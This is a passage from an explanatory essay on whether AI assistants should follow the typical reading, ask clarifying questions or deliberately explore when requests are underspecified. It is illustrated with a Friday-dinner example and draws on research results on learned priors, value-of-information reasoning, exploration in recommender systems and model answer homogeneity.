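In the dinner example, a count of what people ordered supported the typical reading, but assistants often lack such a count. A measured population share describes particular people over a particular period. A model's learned prior is whatever its training makes it treat as likely when a request leaves something open. Both can serve as a population prior, but the learned one may not match any real population.

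Models disagree about what people in general want, so they can't all be right. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models for the probability that a given traveller would fly to each of 300 US airports, and ran similar tests with restaurants and household products. Each model gave much the same favourites when asked repeatedly. But even among three sizes of the same model, Llama, any two named the same top destination for only 5% to 30% of the traveller descriptions. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the answers with real travel data, so their results don't show which model was closest.

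Shopping agents show the same disagreement. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) told three models to choose what "would work well for a typical person". Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. The choice also depended on where a product appeared on the page, and after an update, Gemini favored the top row instead of the bottom one. Those models are now old, but what a typical person wants presumably didn't change with the update.

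Chen, Weng and Moro compared models' recommendations with real restaurant visits, estimated from phone locations. They calculated that if a tenth of dining decisions followed the recommendations, an average McDonald's would lose about $42,000 a year and an average independent restaurant would gain about $14,000. This shows that "what the model suggests" and "what most people choose" are different defaults, though it doesn't prove that the recommendations are bad, because someone who asks for a restaurant may not want to hear about McDonald's. In Huang and colleagues' restaurant test, which was about likely choices instead of recommendations, the favourites included Starbucks, Chipotle and Subway.

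A learned prior can also be about right on average but too narrow. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compared 29 models with 547 people and found that the models were slightly more averse to risk and varied less from one another. A cautious default would suit the average person in that sample fairly well, but models that resemble one another are a poor guide to how much people differ. The number of imaginary orders in the Bayesian calculation depends on that spread.

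Learned priors also weaken the argument from predictability. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would meet requirements that a prompt left out. They did so almost perfectly in 41% of cases, and did best on common formatting habits such as opening with a summary. But when a developer updated the model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. A delivery company can publish its figures and say when they change, but users have no easy way to find out that a model's default assumptions have changed.

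### Stating the assumption

Supporters of the typical reading can answer much of this by pointing out that the guess doesn't have to be right if the person can easily correct it. "I'll order pizza, as most people do on Fridays, unless you'd like something else" takes two seconds to read. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares the expected benefit of asking with that of acting immediately. When simulated users could correct its answers afterwards, the system often calculated that asking first would add nothing.

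In three of UNDERSPEC-DR's four conditions, runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than runs that showed no awareness of a gap. This result may not count against this reply. If the unnoticed gaps were milder, the comparison doesn't show that stating an assumption did any harm. The study also gave users no chance to respond. In the fungus example, DR Tulu wrote that it was interpreting the question as being about two kinds of system, and its score fell from 75 to 25. A real researcher could have read that sentence and replied with the name of the species.

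A wrong assumption is easier to correct when the user sees it early. A researcher who sees it before the search begins loses a few seconds, but one who finds it on page nine of the report has to work out what went wrong, rewrite the question and wait for a second report. Similarly, a dinner order is easy to change until the restaurant starts cooking.

The person also has to notice the mistake. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people an assistant's answer that broke a requirement in their instructions, and only six noticed. The requirements came from a scenario the researchers had written, and people probably pay more attention to their own requests. Still, an unstated assumption would be harder to catch than a broken instruction, because the person has nothing written down to check it against.

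## The case for asking

A clarifying question shows the person the gap before the assistant fills it, so they don't have to spot a wrong guess afterwards. Supporters of asking also think the decision belongs to the person, who has to live with the result. Pranav M R and colleagues describe this in terms of authorship. When an assistant fills every gap itself, few of the many decisions in the result are the person's own.

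Asking also works when this Friday is different from past ones. An assistant can't learn from past orders, or from figures for the whole population, that a friend with a peanut allergy is coming. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), which tests how well AI agents gather facts from people, uses cases like this, in which only the person knows something the decision depends on.

Supporters also hope that questions make people think. If an assistant asks "What would you like on Friday?" rather than defaulting to Thai, the user may consider something else.

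### When a question is worth the bother

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out twelve rules for software that shares control with its user. The fifth is to ask the user about important uncertainties, while taking into account the harm of bothering them needlessly. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated how likely they were to want to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was middling, and drafted an appointment when it was high. Horvitz noted that these thresholds can change. For instance, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts.

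Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same reasoning to language models. In simplified notation, their rule is:

value of a question = Σ p(y) × V(after y) − V(now)

- *y* is a possible answer, and p(y) is how likely the assistant thinks that answer is.
- V(now) is the expected worth of the best action the assistant could take without asking.
- V(after y) is the expected worth of the best action once it has heard answer *y*.
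- Σ means adding up over all the possible answers.

The assistant should ask if this value is greater than the cost of the question to the person in time and effort.

Suppose the right dinner is worth 10 to this person and a wrong one is worth 4. The Bayesian calculation put the chance of Thai at 60%, so ordering it without asking is worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6

If the person knows what they want and says so, the assistant gets the meal right whatever the answer, which is worth 10. Asking therefore adds 2.4, and the assistant should ask if the drawbacks of asking amount to less than that. At 90% confidence, ordering without asking is worth 9.4, so asking adds only 0.6.

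When the answer would remove all doubt, the value of a question is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm the mistake would do. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" therefore works badly. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that nobody at the table has a peanut allergy, and serving peanuts to someone who does would be worth −1,000. Asking about allergies is then worth 101, while asking about the cuisine was worth 0.6 at the same level of confidence.

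A question is useful only if some answer would change what the assistant does. *From Questions to Decisions* scores each hidden fact by how much worse the decision could turn out without it, and includes, as a control, facts that leave the best plan unchanged. An assistant can also ask about some gaps and guess the others. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models an assistant that asks about a few features of the result and guesses the rest from what the population prefers. For Friday's dinner, an assistant might ask about the cuisine and how many people are eating but take the address from the record.

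In practice, the assistant has to estimate all these probabilities itself. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do so while guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping. Their method matched or beat the best rival rules in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned those rules to each task. But when they set the penalty for each question so high that the best policy was to ask none, Gemini asked anyway and scored worse than if it had asked nothing. The method also applies the same penalty to every question. The researchers admit this is a simplification, and a fifth question about dinner is surely more annoying than the first.

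### Training a model to ask better questions

An assistant could ask countless things about any request, and most of the answers wouldn't help. In October 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues reported an attempt to train a model to find the questions that would. They used image generation as a test case and started from very detailed descriptions that people had written of photographs. The training worked like this:

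1. **Remove details.** A language model split each description into at least 20 details. The researchers' program hid between 1 and 15 of them, picking important ones more often, and a model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request.
2. **Ask.** The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, saw only that request. It put questions to a simulated user, another model that had the full description but was supposed to reveal only what the assistant asked about.
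3. **Write.** The assistant wrote its own description of the image.
4. **Score.** A judge model checked what share of the hidden details appeared in the new description, and that share was the reward.

The assistant held 32 conversations about each request, and training reinforced its behavior in those that scored above average. One version trained with patient users, who answered every question. Another trained with impatient users, who could stop at any point and became more likely to as the conversation went on.

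The researchers tested the models on 78 new descriptions, allowing one question per hidden detail. With a patient user, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the patient-trained version 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. Training with impatient users brought no clear benefit, even in tests with impatient users, where that version recovered 65.9% and the patient-trained one 69.1%. When the researchers let the two trained versions decide when to stop asking, both stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

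The team then ran a preregistered study, meaning that they had recorded their plan in advance, with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a request for an image like it. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, until the participant chose to stop. Everyone did three rounds with the untrained model and three with the patient-trained one. These are the averages per round:

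| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in match between descriptions | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in match between images | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 8 min 54 s | 7 min 20 s |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |

The first two rows show how much similarity to the original increased from the participant's first request to the assistant's final version, on a scale where identical items score 1. Training roughly doubled this increase, while participants answered two fewer questions and finished 18% sooner. But they read and wrote more, because the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and drew answers about 17 words longer.

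The gains are small on that scale, and a similarity score doesn't show whether people liked the image better. The researchers also slightly loosened one of their preregistered exclusion rules, which affected three people. A more serious limit is that the task had a known right answer, a photograph that participants could look at whenever they liked. Someone deciding what to have for dinner has no such reference. The study is good evidence for asking people who have an answer and left it out, but it shows much less about people who are undecided or would rather the assistant chose. Both models kept asking until the participant stopped them, so the part with real people didn't test when to ask, only what to ask.

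### How often assistants ask, and how people react

Ordinary chatbots have mostly answered straight away, much as the research agents did with underspecified queries. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people asked two chatbots their own health questions. An unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash asked a clarifying question in 8% of its first replies, while a version that Google had trained to ask did so in 88%. People rated the trained version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference about which to use in future.

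The way the assistant presented its questions made a large difference. When a prototype placed them inconsistently within long answers, only one person in ten answered them directly, and one thought they were rhetorical. For the larger study, Sayres and colleagues kept the questions in the conversation and showed the best answer so far in a panel beside it, so their results reflect the layout as well as the questions.

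Coding agents seem to ask more when the work is harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on 500,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, which asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. Anthropic warns that Claude may still be stopping at the wrong moments.

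The wording of a request also affects how often an assistant asks for clarification. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) studied health professionals using a system that turns questions into database queries. The system asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions they phrased freely, but after fewer than 2% of the fixed questions or the follow-ups it had suggested.

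Zheng and colleagues tested more directly whether questions make people think. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or arranging a group dinner. Half answered two questions before the assistant made its recommendation, and half got a recommendation straight away. Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement the person had been told to follow.

| | Not asked | Asked |
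|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 s | 55 s |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People liked being asked, but afterward they checked the assistant's work less. They were also more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it didn't (43%). In the dinner example, someone who has just chosen Thai over pizza might not notice that the Thai restaurant is over budget.

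Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations followed people's answers and so suited them better. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer. Still, it counts against the hope that questions make people more careful. A question may make someone think about the choice it raises but pay less attention to the rest of the assistant's answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on those other parts.

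### Interruptions and questions people can't answer

Questions interrupt people, and how disruptive they are depends on when they come. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a badly timed interruption can harm the work and takes time to recover from. An assistant can reduce the disruption by asking about Friday's dinner when the person makes the request, instead of during a meeting on Friday afternoon. A couple of good questions seem to bother people very little. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. But the participants were paid volunteers, and the questions were the best 18 of 54 candidates. Someone who faces questions all day might be less patient.

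A harder problem is that people can't always answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes this dilemma in software tasks. Anyone can respond to "Can you provide more details?", but the response may not help much. A question about the internal state of a cache might be very useful, but most users couldn't answer it.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses a distinction from economics to divide product features into three kinds. People can state a preference about some features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they can judge others, and they need an explanation to judge a third kind, such as fabric. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked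 for examples and 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation.

This answers the objection well, because it suggests that the assistant should show two menus instead of asking what flavours the person is in the mood for. A user study by Kim and colleagues supports this, since people doing writing tasks were more satisfied with a model trained to offer options. But Saracay and colleagues counted any preference that people typed in, and some people may have made one up because they were asked for it. Current assistants are also poor at this kind of help. In a simulated shopping test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start, but only 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation with a user who had not yet formed them.

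### Answers from habit, and options that steer

A person can also answer without thinking. If the assistant asks "Thai again?" every Friday and the person always taps "yes", the assistant learns nothing that wasn't already in the record. By the formula, a question that always gets the same answer has no value, however little effort it takes to answer.

Supporters of asking can reply that even a habitual "yes" is more recent than the record, and that the question gave the person a chance to mention the guest with the allergy. The wording may also help, since "What would you like, and is anyone joining you?" takes slightly more thought than "Thai again?", which invites the usual answer. None of these experiments involved asking the same person the same question week after week, so they can't show how quickly people stop paying attention.

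Offering a list creates a different risk, because it may influence the choice. Someone asked "Thai, pizza or Indian?" is less likely to think of Ethiopian. An assistant using the value-of-information method tends to offer such lists, since it can work out what a question is worth only if it can list the possible answers. For this reason, Dong and colleagues allowed only multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The risk is greatest for people who have no preference yet. Kim and colleagues concede that an assistant has more influence over what such people come to want, and that the simulated users in their study could discover only wishes they were already disposed to have.

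The assistant can take sensible precautions, such as varying the order of the options and always including "something else". Zheng and colleagues gave each option in their questions a benefit and a downside, which seems fairer than listing names alone, though they didn't test whether it changed what people chose. A silent default probably steers people at least as much as a question does, because it gives them one option without showing them any others.

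### Asking first or stating an assumption

If an assistant states its guess instead of asking, the person has to respond only when the guess is wrong, but the assistant relies on them to object.

In the dinner example, suppose the inconvenience to the person is 0.5 for answering a question, 1 for correcting a stated guess, and still 6 for a wrong meal. At 60% confidence, the stated guess is wrong four times in ten, and the person would have to correct 95% of those mistakes for stating a guess to work as well as asking. At 90% confidence, they would have to correct only 20%. These values are invented, but they suggest that an assistant should ask when it is quite unsure and state its assumption when it is fairly confident.

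*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using GPT-5.4 and simulated users. The tasks were answering ambiguous questions, writing database queries and drawing charts. If the model guessed wrongly, the user told it what its mistake was. The table averages the results over the three tasks.

| Instructions to the model | Final accuracy | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Conversations without such faults |
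|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 29% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 64% | 3.3 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 24% |
| Ask selectively | 68% | 2.1 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 39% |

Without instructions to ask, the model usually guessed. Telling it to ask halved its wrong assumptions but made conversations much longer, partly because it repeated itself and asked irrelevant questions (the last column counts these questions as faults too). Final accuracy was similar either way. The best results came from instructions that the researchers refined by reviewing 600 conversations for both kinds of mistake.

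The simulated users made guessing look better than it would be with real people, because they caught every wrong assumption immediately. Most people in Zheng and colleagues' pilot did not notice that a requirement had been broken.

An action based on a stated assumption also has to be reversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer platform were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where a change is often easier to undo than a dinner order.

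An assistant can also combine the two approaches. Horvitz recommended "doing less" when unsure. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email meant, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user pick the day. A dinner assistant could put the usual Thai order in the basket, show an Indian restaurant next to it, and wait for the person to press "pay".

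## The case for deliberate variety

Someone who has never eaten Ethiopian food can't tell an assistant whether they like it until they try it, and neither their order history nor other people's habits will settle the question. Supporters of deliberate variety argue that an assistant that always acts on its best guess never gathers this kind of information. If it orders from the same Thai restaurant every Friday, it won't find out whether the user likes Ethiopian food.

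Engineers describe this as a trade-off between exploration, which means trying other options to learn about them, and exploitation, which means acting on the best current guess. Sometimes an outside event forces people to explore. A strike on the London Underground, for example, made commuters try new routes, and some of them kept using those routes afterwards. Without such an event, someone has to decide that trying a new dinner tonight is worth it, even though it will probably be worse than the usual one.

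### When a trial pays for itself

Suppose dinner from the usual restaurant is worth 7 to this person. An unfamiliar restaurant has a 30% chance of being worth 9 and a 70% chance of being worth only 4, so on average it is worth:

0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5

Trying it tonight therefore lowers tonight's expected value by 1.5. If it is good, the person can switch, and every later Friday is worth 2 more. If it is bad, they go back to the usual place and lose nothing further. The expected gain on each later Friday is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

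| Later Fridays | Expected gain | Cost tonight | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 1.5 | +4.5 |
| 51 | 30.6 | 1.5 | +29.1 |

Trying an unfamiliar restaurant is worthwhile if at least three Fridays remain, even though the usual restaurant is the better guess on any single night. If the new restaurant is bad, the same calculation applies to the next unfamiliar one with the same odds, but with one fewer Friday left. On average the person would have a little over two bad dinners before finding a good one.

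The case is stronger if the person has grown tired of the usual restaurant. If it is now worth only 6 to them, a trial loses 0.5 that night and gains 0.9 on each later Friday, so one later Friday is enough to make up the loss.

The same trial is a mistake for a one-off anniversary dinner. It still has a 70% chance of disappointing, and the person has no later anniversary dinner where they can use what they learn. The lesson might help on ordinary Fridays, but an ordinary Friday is a better time to learn it because less is at stake. Someone who wants to celebrate somewhere new should try the place a few weeks before.

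All this assumes that one meal is enough to judge a restaurant and that the assistant finds out how much the user liked it. But a restaurant can have a bad night, and if the assistant only sees that nobody cancelled the order, it can't tell a meal the user would rate 9 from one they would rate 4.

### Two standard methods

An assistant rarely knows the odds this precisely, or how many Fridays are left. The simplest standard method, called epsilon-greedy, does without both. Epsilon is the share of occasions on which it picks at random, here 10%:

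1. Keep an average score for each restaurant from the dinners so far.
2. On 90% of Fridays, order from the restaurant with the highest average.
3. On the other 10%, pick a restaurant at random.
4. Add the result to that restaurant's average.

This produces about five random dinners a year. The method is easy to build but wasteful, because a random dinner may come from a restaurant the person already dislikes, and the random picks continue long after the method has found a good restaurant.

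Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, concentrates its trials where there is still something to learn:

1. For each restaurant, keep a list of what a dinner there might be worth and how likely each value is.
2. Draw one value at random from each list, according to those likelihoods.
3. Order from the restaurant with the highest draw.
4. Use the result to update that restaurant's list.

In the example, the method always draws a 7 for the usual restaurant. Three times in ten it draws a 9 for the unfamiliar one and orders from there instead, so the person tries the new place after about three Fridays on average. One dinner removes the uncertainty, and after that the method orders from the new place either always or never. Epsilon-greedy would take 20 Fridays on average to try it, because half of its random picks between the two restaurants would land on the usual one.

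Neither method takes the occasion into account. Thompson sampling has the same 30% chance of trying the unfamiliar restaurant on the anniversary as on any other night, so the assistant needs some other way to identify occasions when it shouldn't experiment.

### Evidence from recommendation platforms

Most of the evidence about exploration comes from services that recommend videos, music or products. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested several approaches at Google on a platform with billions of users. One version of the recommender earned a bonus for spreading its recommendations more widely. Another earned extra credit when someone enjoyed an item from a topic they hadn't touched in the past week. Before testing them live, the researchers compared both with the original on past data:

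| Version | Accuracy | Variety of topics | Enjoyed surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Bonus for spreading widely | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Credit for surprises people enjoyed | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |

The last column shows the share of recommendations that people enjoyed and that came from a topic new to them. Both changes produced the same amount of variety and made the system less accurate, but only the second led people to more new things they liked.

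The live tests fitted this pattern. Spreading recommendations widely did not significantly improve the platform's measure of overall enjoyment, but rewarding surprises that people enjoyed did. Over six weeks, people in the group with rewarded surprises also engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap kept growing. This suggests that the dinner assistant should choose something unfamiliar that the person has some reason to like. Someone who enjoys spicy stews might like Ethiopian food, but probably wouldn't like a restaurant picked at random.

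Other tests of exploration have often looked neutral or even negative. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su and colleagues (2023), also at Google, argue that A/B tests, the usual method, miss much of the benefit. An A/B test gives two randomly chosen groups different versions of a service and compares them. If both groups draw on the same catalogue, a good new video that one group helps to discover can soon reach the other, and the difference between them disappears. The researchers therefore designed experiments that measured how exploration changed the catalogue, then linked its growth to people's long-term experience.

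More recent live experiments have used language models to suggest new interests. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a small version of Google's Gemini to describe each person's existing interests and propose related new ones. In a test lasting over 30 days on a video platform, watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04%. For someone who watches an hour a day, that is less than two extra seconds a day. The control group had no descriptions of existing or new interests, so the gain may be due as much to better summaries of existing interests as to the new ones.

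Once a video appeared on their screen, people were 13.6% more likely to watch it if it came from a proposed new interest rather than an existing one. This figure may overstate the case for exploration, because a separate ranking system selected which videos appeared. It showed videos from new interests 41% less often, so the ones people saw were probably the most promising.

The Chinese shopping app Dewu tried something similar on 10% of its users. According to *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), the system worked out up to 16 potential interests per person from a month of searches and found 40 products for each. Two measures of novelty rose by 4.6% and 4.9%. The researchers also think the app's other recommendations became more novel, because the rest of the system learned from people's responses to the new products.

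### Who gains from exploration

Many of these results measure what the platform wants. Chen and colleagues found that their best version moved more users from "casual" (visiting on one to four days in a fortnight) to "core", and they treat this as a sign of a better long-term experience. It might be, but someone who was happy visiting twice a fortnight has not obviously gained by visiting every day. The growth in the number of topics is better evidence that people found new things they liked, although it measures only what they clicked and watched.

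Exploration can also benefit creators and other users while leaving one person worse off. When a platform shows a new video to find out whether anyone likes it, the first viewers waste their time if it's bad, while the creator and later viewers get most of the benefit if it's good. A delivery company could send this person to a new restaurant to learn whether to recommend it to everyone else. The restaurant calculation doesn't justify that, because it included only the benefit to the person's own later Fridays. An assistant that works for the person should leave out the benefit to others, unless the person has agreed to help.

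Platforms try to limit the harm from exploration. *Where to Explore* (Chen and Hegde, 2025) describes a streaming service with over 100 million monthly users, where exploration often hurt short-term business results. The service put exploratory titles in a separate container, at a point on the page where people were already less engaged. A dinner assistant can't confine its experiments to a less important spot, because the person eats only one dinner.

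### What a theorem about variety shows

There is also a mathematical argument for variety. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a recommender whose user's tastes change with what they choose. In each round, the system offers a menu of a few items from a larger catalogue, and the person picks one:

chance of picking an item = that item's score ÷ total score of everything on the menu

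The scores depend on the person's past choices, so eating Thai can make Thai more attractive, or less. The system earns a reward, such as advertising revenue, that depends on what the person picks. It must also keep their choices varied, as measured by entropy:

H = −Σ vᵢ log vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the share of past choices that went to item *i*. Entropy is zero when someone always picks the same thing and highest when they pick everything equally often. Eight Thai dinners, one pizza and one Indian meal give an entropy of 0.64, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three cuisines.

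Agarwal and Brown measure success by regret, the difference between the reward the system gets and what the best policy in some comparison group would have gotten. They prove that no algorithm can do nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed way of choosing menus, even when given an exact model of how the person's tastes respond. Some policies work well only if the system commits to them early, and it can't recover from a wrong start.

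The task becomes possible if the system is compared only with patterns of choice that are varied enough and that it could bring about regardless of the person's earlier choices. Total regret over *T* rounds then grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4). The average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Every item must keep some minimum appeal, whatever the person has chosen before. With menus of two from a catalogue of 100 restaurants, each restaurant would need a score of at least 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a steakhouse would fall short of that for a vegetarian. The algorithm also begins with a learning stage in which it steers the person towards choosing everything about equally often, so someone who strongly prefers Thai food might stop using it before that stage ends.

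So the theorem gives a reason to favour variety for the recommender's own benefit, because variety avoids leading people into habits that the recommender can't easily reverse. It doesn't prove that variety makes people better off, since regret measures the recommender's lost reward and the model simply assumes the entropy requirement. A policy that drove someone deep into one habit might even earn more reward, since the theorem compares the algorithm only with varied policies.

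### Too much variety

One objection to deliberate variety is that people may overestimate how much variety they will want later (Simonson, 1990; Read and Loewenstein, 1995). Someone who plans four Friday dinners in one sitting might choose four cuisines because they see the choices side by side. But the meals are a week apart, and by the next Friday they may be happy to have Thai again.

This is a good reason for an assistant not to take "I'd like more variety" too literally or fill a whole month with new restaurants in response. It is a weaker reason against suggesting one new restaurant, which the person can judge after eating there.

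How much exploration is too much probably depends on the person. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines a saturation point, beyond which more exploration stops improving a user's recommendations and may make them worse, and argues that applying the same pressure to everyone can treat some users unfairly. The amount of history may matter too. In *Exploration on Demand* (2025), language models compared recommendation lists with and without exploration. They chose the lists without it 52% to 62% of the time for users with 10 past interactions, but chose the exploratory lists 61% to 73% of the time for users with 50. The result is weak evidence of what real people would prefer, though it makes sense that a system needs to know someone fairly well before it can surprise them pleasantly.

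The right amount of variety can also change from one visit to the next. *Diversifying by Intent in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a system for a very large content platform that first estimates whether the person currently wants to explore, then updates that estimate as it fills each position on the page. A dinner assistant could more simply treat "the usual, please" as a request not to experiment.

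### Silent substitution and open offers

Consent is a more serious problem. A person who asks an assistant to order dinner has agreed to let it choose a meal, but not to let it experiment on them. On a video site, they can scroll past an exploratory recommendation. If the assistant orders Ethiopian instead of Thai without telling them, they find out only when the food arrives, and in the restaurant example seven in ten such experiments end badly.

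Supporters of variety can reply that exploration doesn't have to be secret. Alongside the usual Thai order, the assistant can write, "There's also an Ethiopian place nearby that does spicy stews. Would you like to try it?" The person can say no because it's their anniversary, or because they have had a long week, and the assistant doesn't need to know either fact. Someone who enjoys surprises could instead give standing permission for one new restaurant a month, up to a certain price. (Whether widening a person's tastes in this way is itself preference shaping is a separate question.)

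An open offer will lead to fewer trials, because a person with a strong habit will often take the usual. If they accepted one offer in five, they would try the new restaurant on average four Fridays later than if the assistant had ordered from it without asking. At 0.6 a Friday, the delay would take 2.4 off the year's expected gain of 29. That loss seems small enough to justify letting them choose.

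Two recent experiments suggest that people take up open offers, especially when the offer comes with a reason. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this for two weeks on a YouTube Music shelf that recommends unfamiliar music. The control group saw short stock phrases such as "For Fans of" and an artist's name. The other group saw reasons Gemini wrote for them personally, along with some extra artists it suggested. Engagement with the shelf rose by 22%, and a measure of discovery rose by 8% (plausible range 1% to 15%).

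Liu and colleagues then removed one part at a time. Engagement fell almost as far without the written reasons as it did without the whole system, but it hardly changed without the extra artists. The written reasons therefore accounted for most of the system's effect on engagement. Discovery fell when either part was missing, so both helped people find something new.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a test on a streaming service in which the effect was much smaller. Tens of millions of members took part for five weeks, and the control group saw no explanations. Explanations shifted viewing towards titles that members hadn't watched before by 0.2% and increased the number of sessions in which people found something to play by 0.3%. The YouTube Music figures cover a single shelf, which may explain some of the difference.

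Neither experiment compared an open offer with a silent substitution, since both groups could see what they were choosing. A reason that persuades someone to try a restaurant also isn't necessarily a good one. In the YouTube Music project, an automated judge passed only 74% of the sampled groups of recommendations, even after the researchers improved the instructions. An assistant that can persuade people to try things needs to be honest about how unsure it is.

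### Asking a model for something different

Assistants built on language models often give similar answers when asked the same open-ended question repeatedly, even though the models choose their words partly at random. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Switching to another model added only a little variety, since answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

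These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same style. Still, 80% of the 750 metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models compared time to a river. They point out that people have used that metaphor since antiquity, so the models may just be copying human habits.

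*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open models with volunteers' answers to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.86 between repeated answers from one model, 0.75 between answers from different models and 0.66 between answers from different people. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', but cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model and a group of people. Each prompt had only about three human answers, and in Basque people's answers were more alike than those from different models. Overall, though, asking a second model adds some variety, and asking other people adds more.

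Changing the prompt helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance.

The deeper problem for the dinner assistant is that repeated sampling varies its answers according to what a language model is likely to write, whereas Thompson sampling uses uncertainty about what this person might enjoy. If the model names one restaurant 80% of the time, five attempts at "somewhere different" will all produce that restaurant about one time in three. The assistant would do better to start from a list of real restaurants and remove the ones the person has already tried. YouTube Music does much the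 same with artists. It checks Gemini's suggestions against a database, because the model sometimes invented musicians, and then removes everyone the listener has already heard.

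## Whether past choices show what a person wants now

Someone who orders Thai food several Fridays in a row may really like it. The repetition may also come from state dependence, where one order makes the next more likely, because the person now knows the menu and the app puts the restaurant at the top. Or the person may never have tried most of the other places nearby.

In all three cases, Thai is a good prediction of what the person would order next Friday. But the assistant needs to know what they would be glad to eat, which differs among the three. Someone who likes Thai best would be worse off if the assistant ordered Ethiopian. Someone who orders it from habit might be just as happy with several other dinners, and someone who has never explored the alternatives may be missing a better one.

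### Separating taste from habit

Economists face the same problem with grocery brands, because shoppers tend to buy whatever they bought last time. A common kind of model gives each option a score on each occasion:

score = lasting taste − effect of price + γ × (1 if the person chose it last time, otherwise 0)

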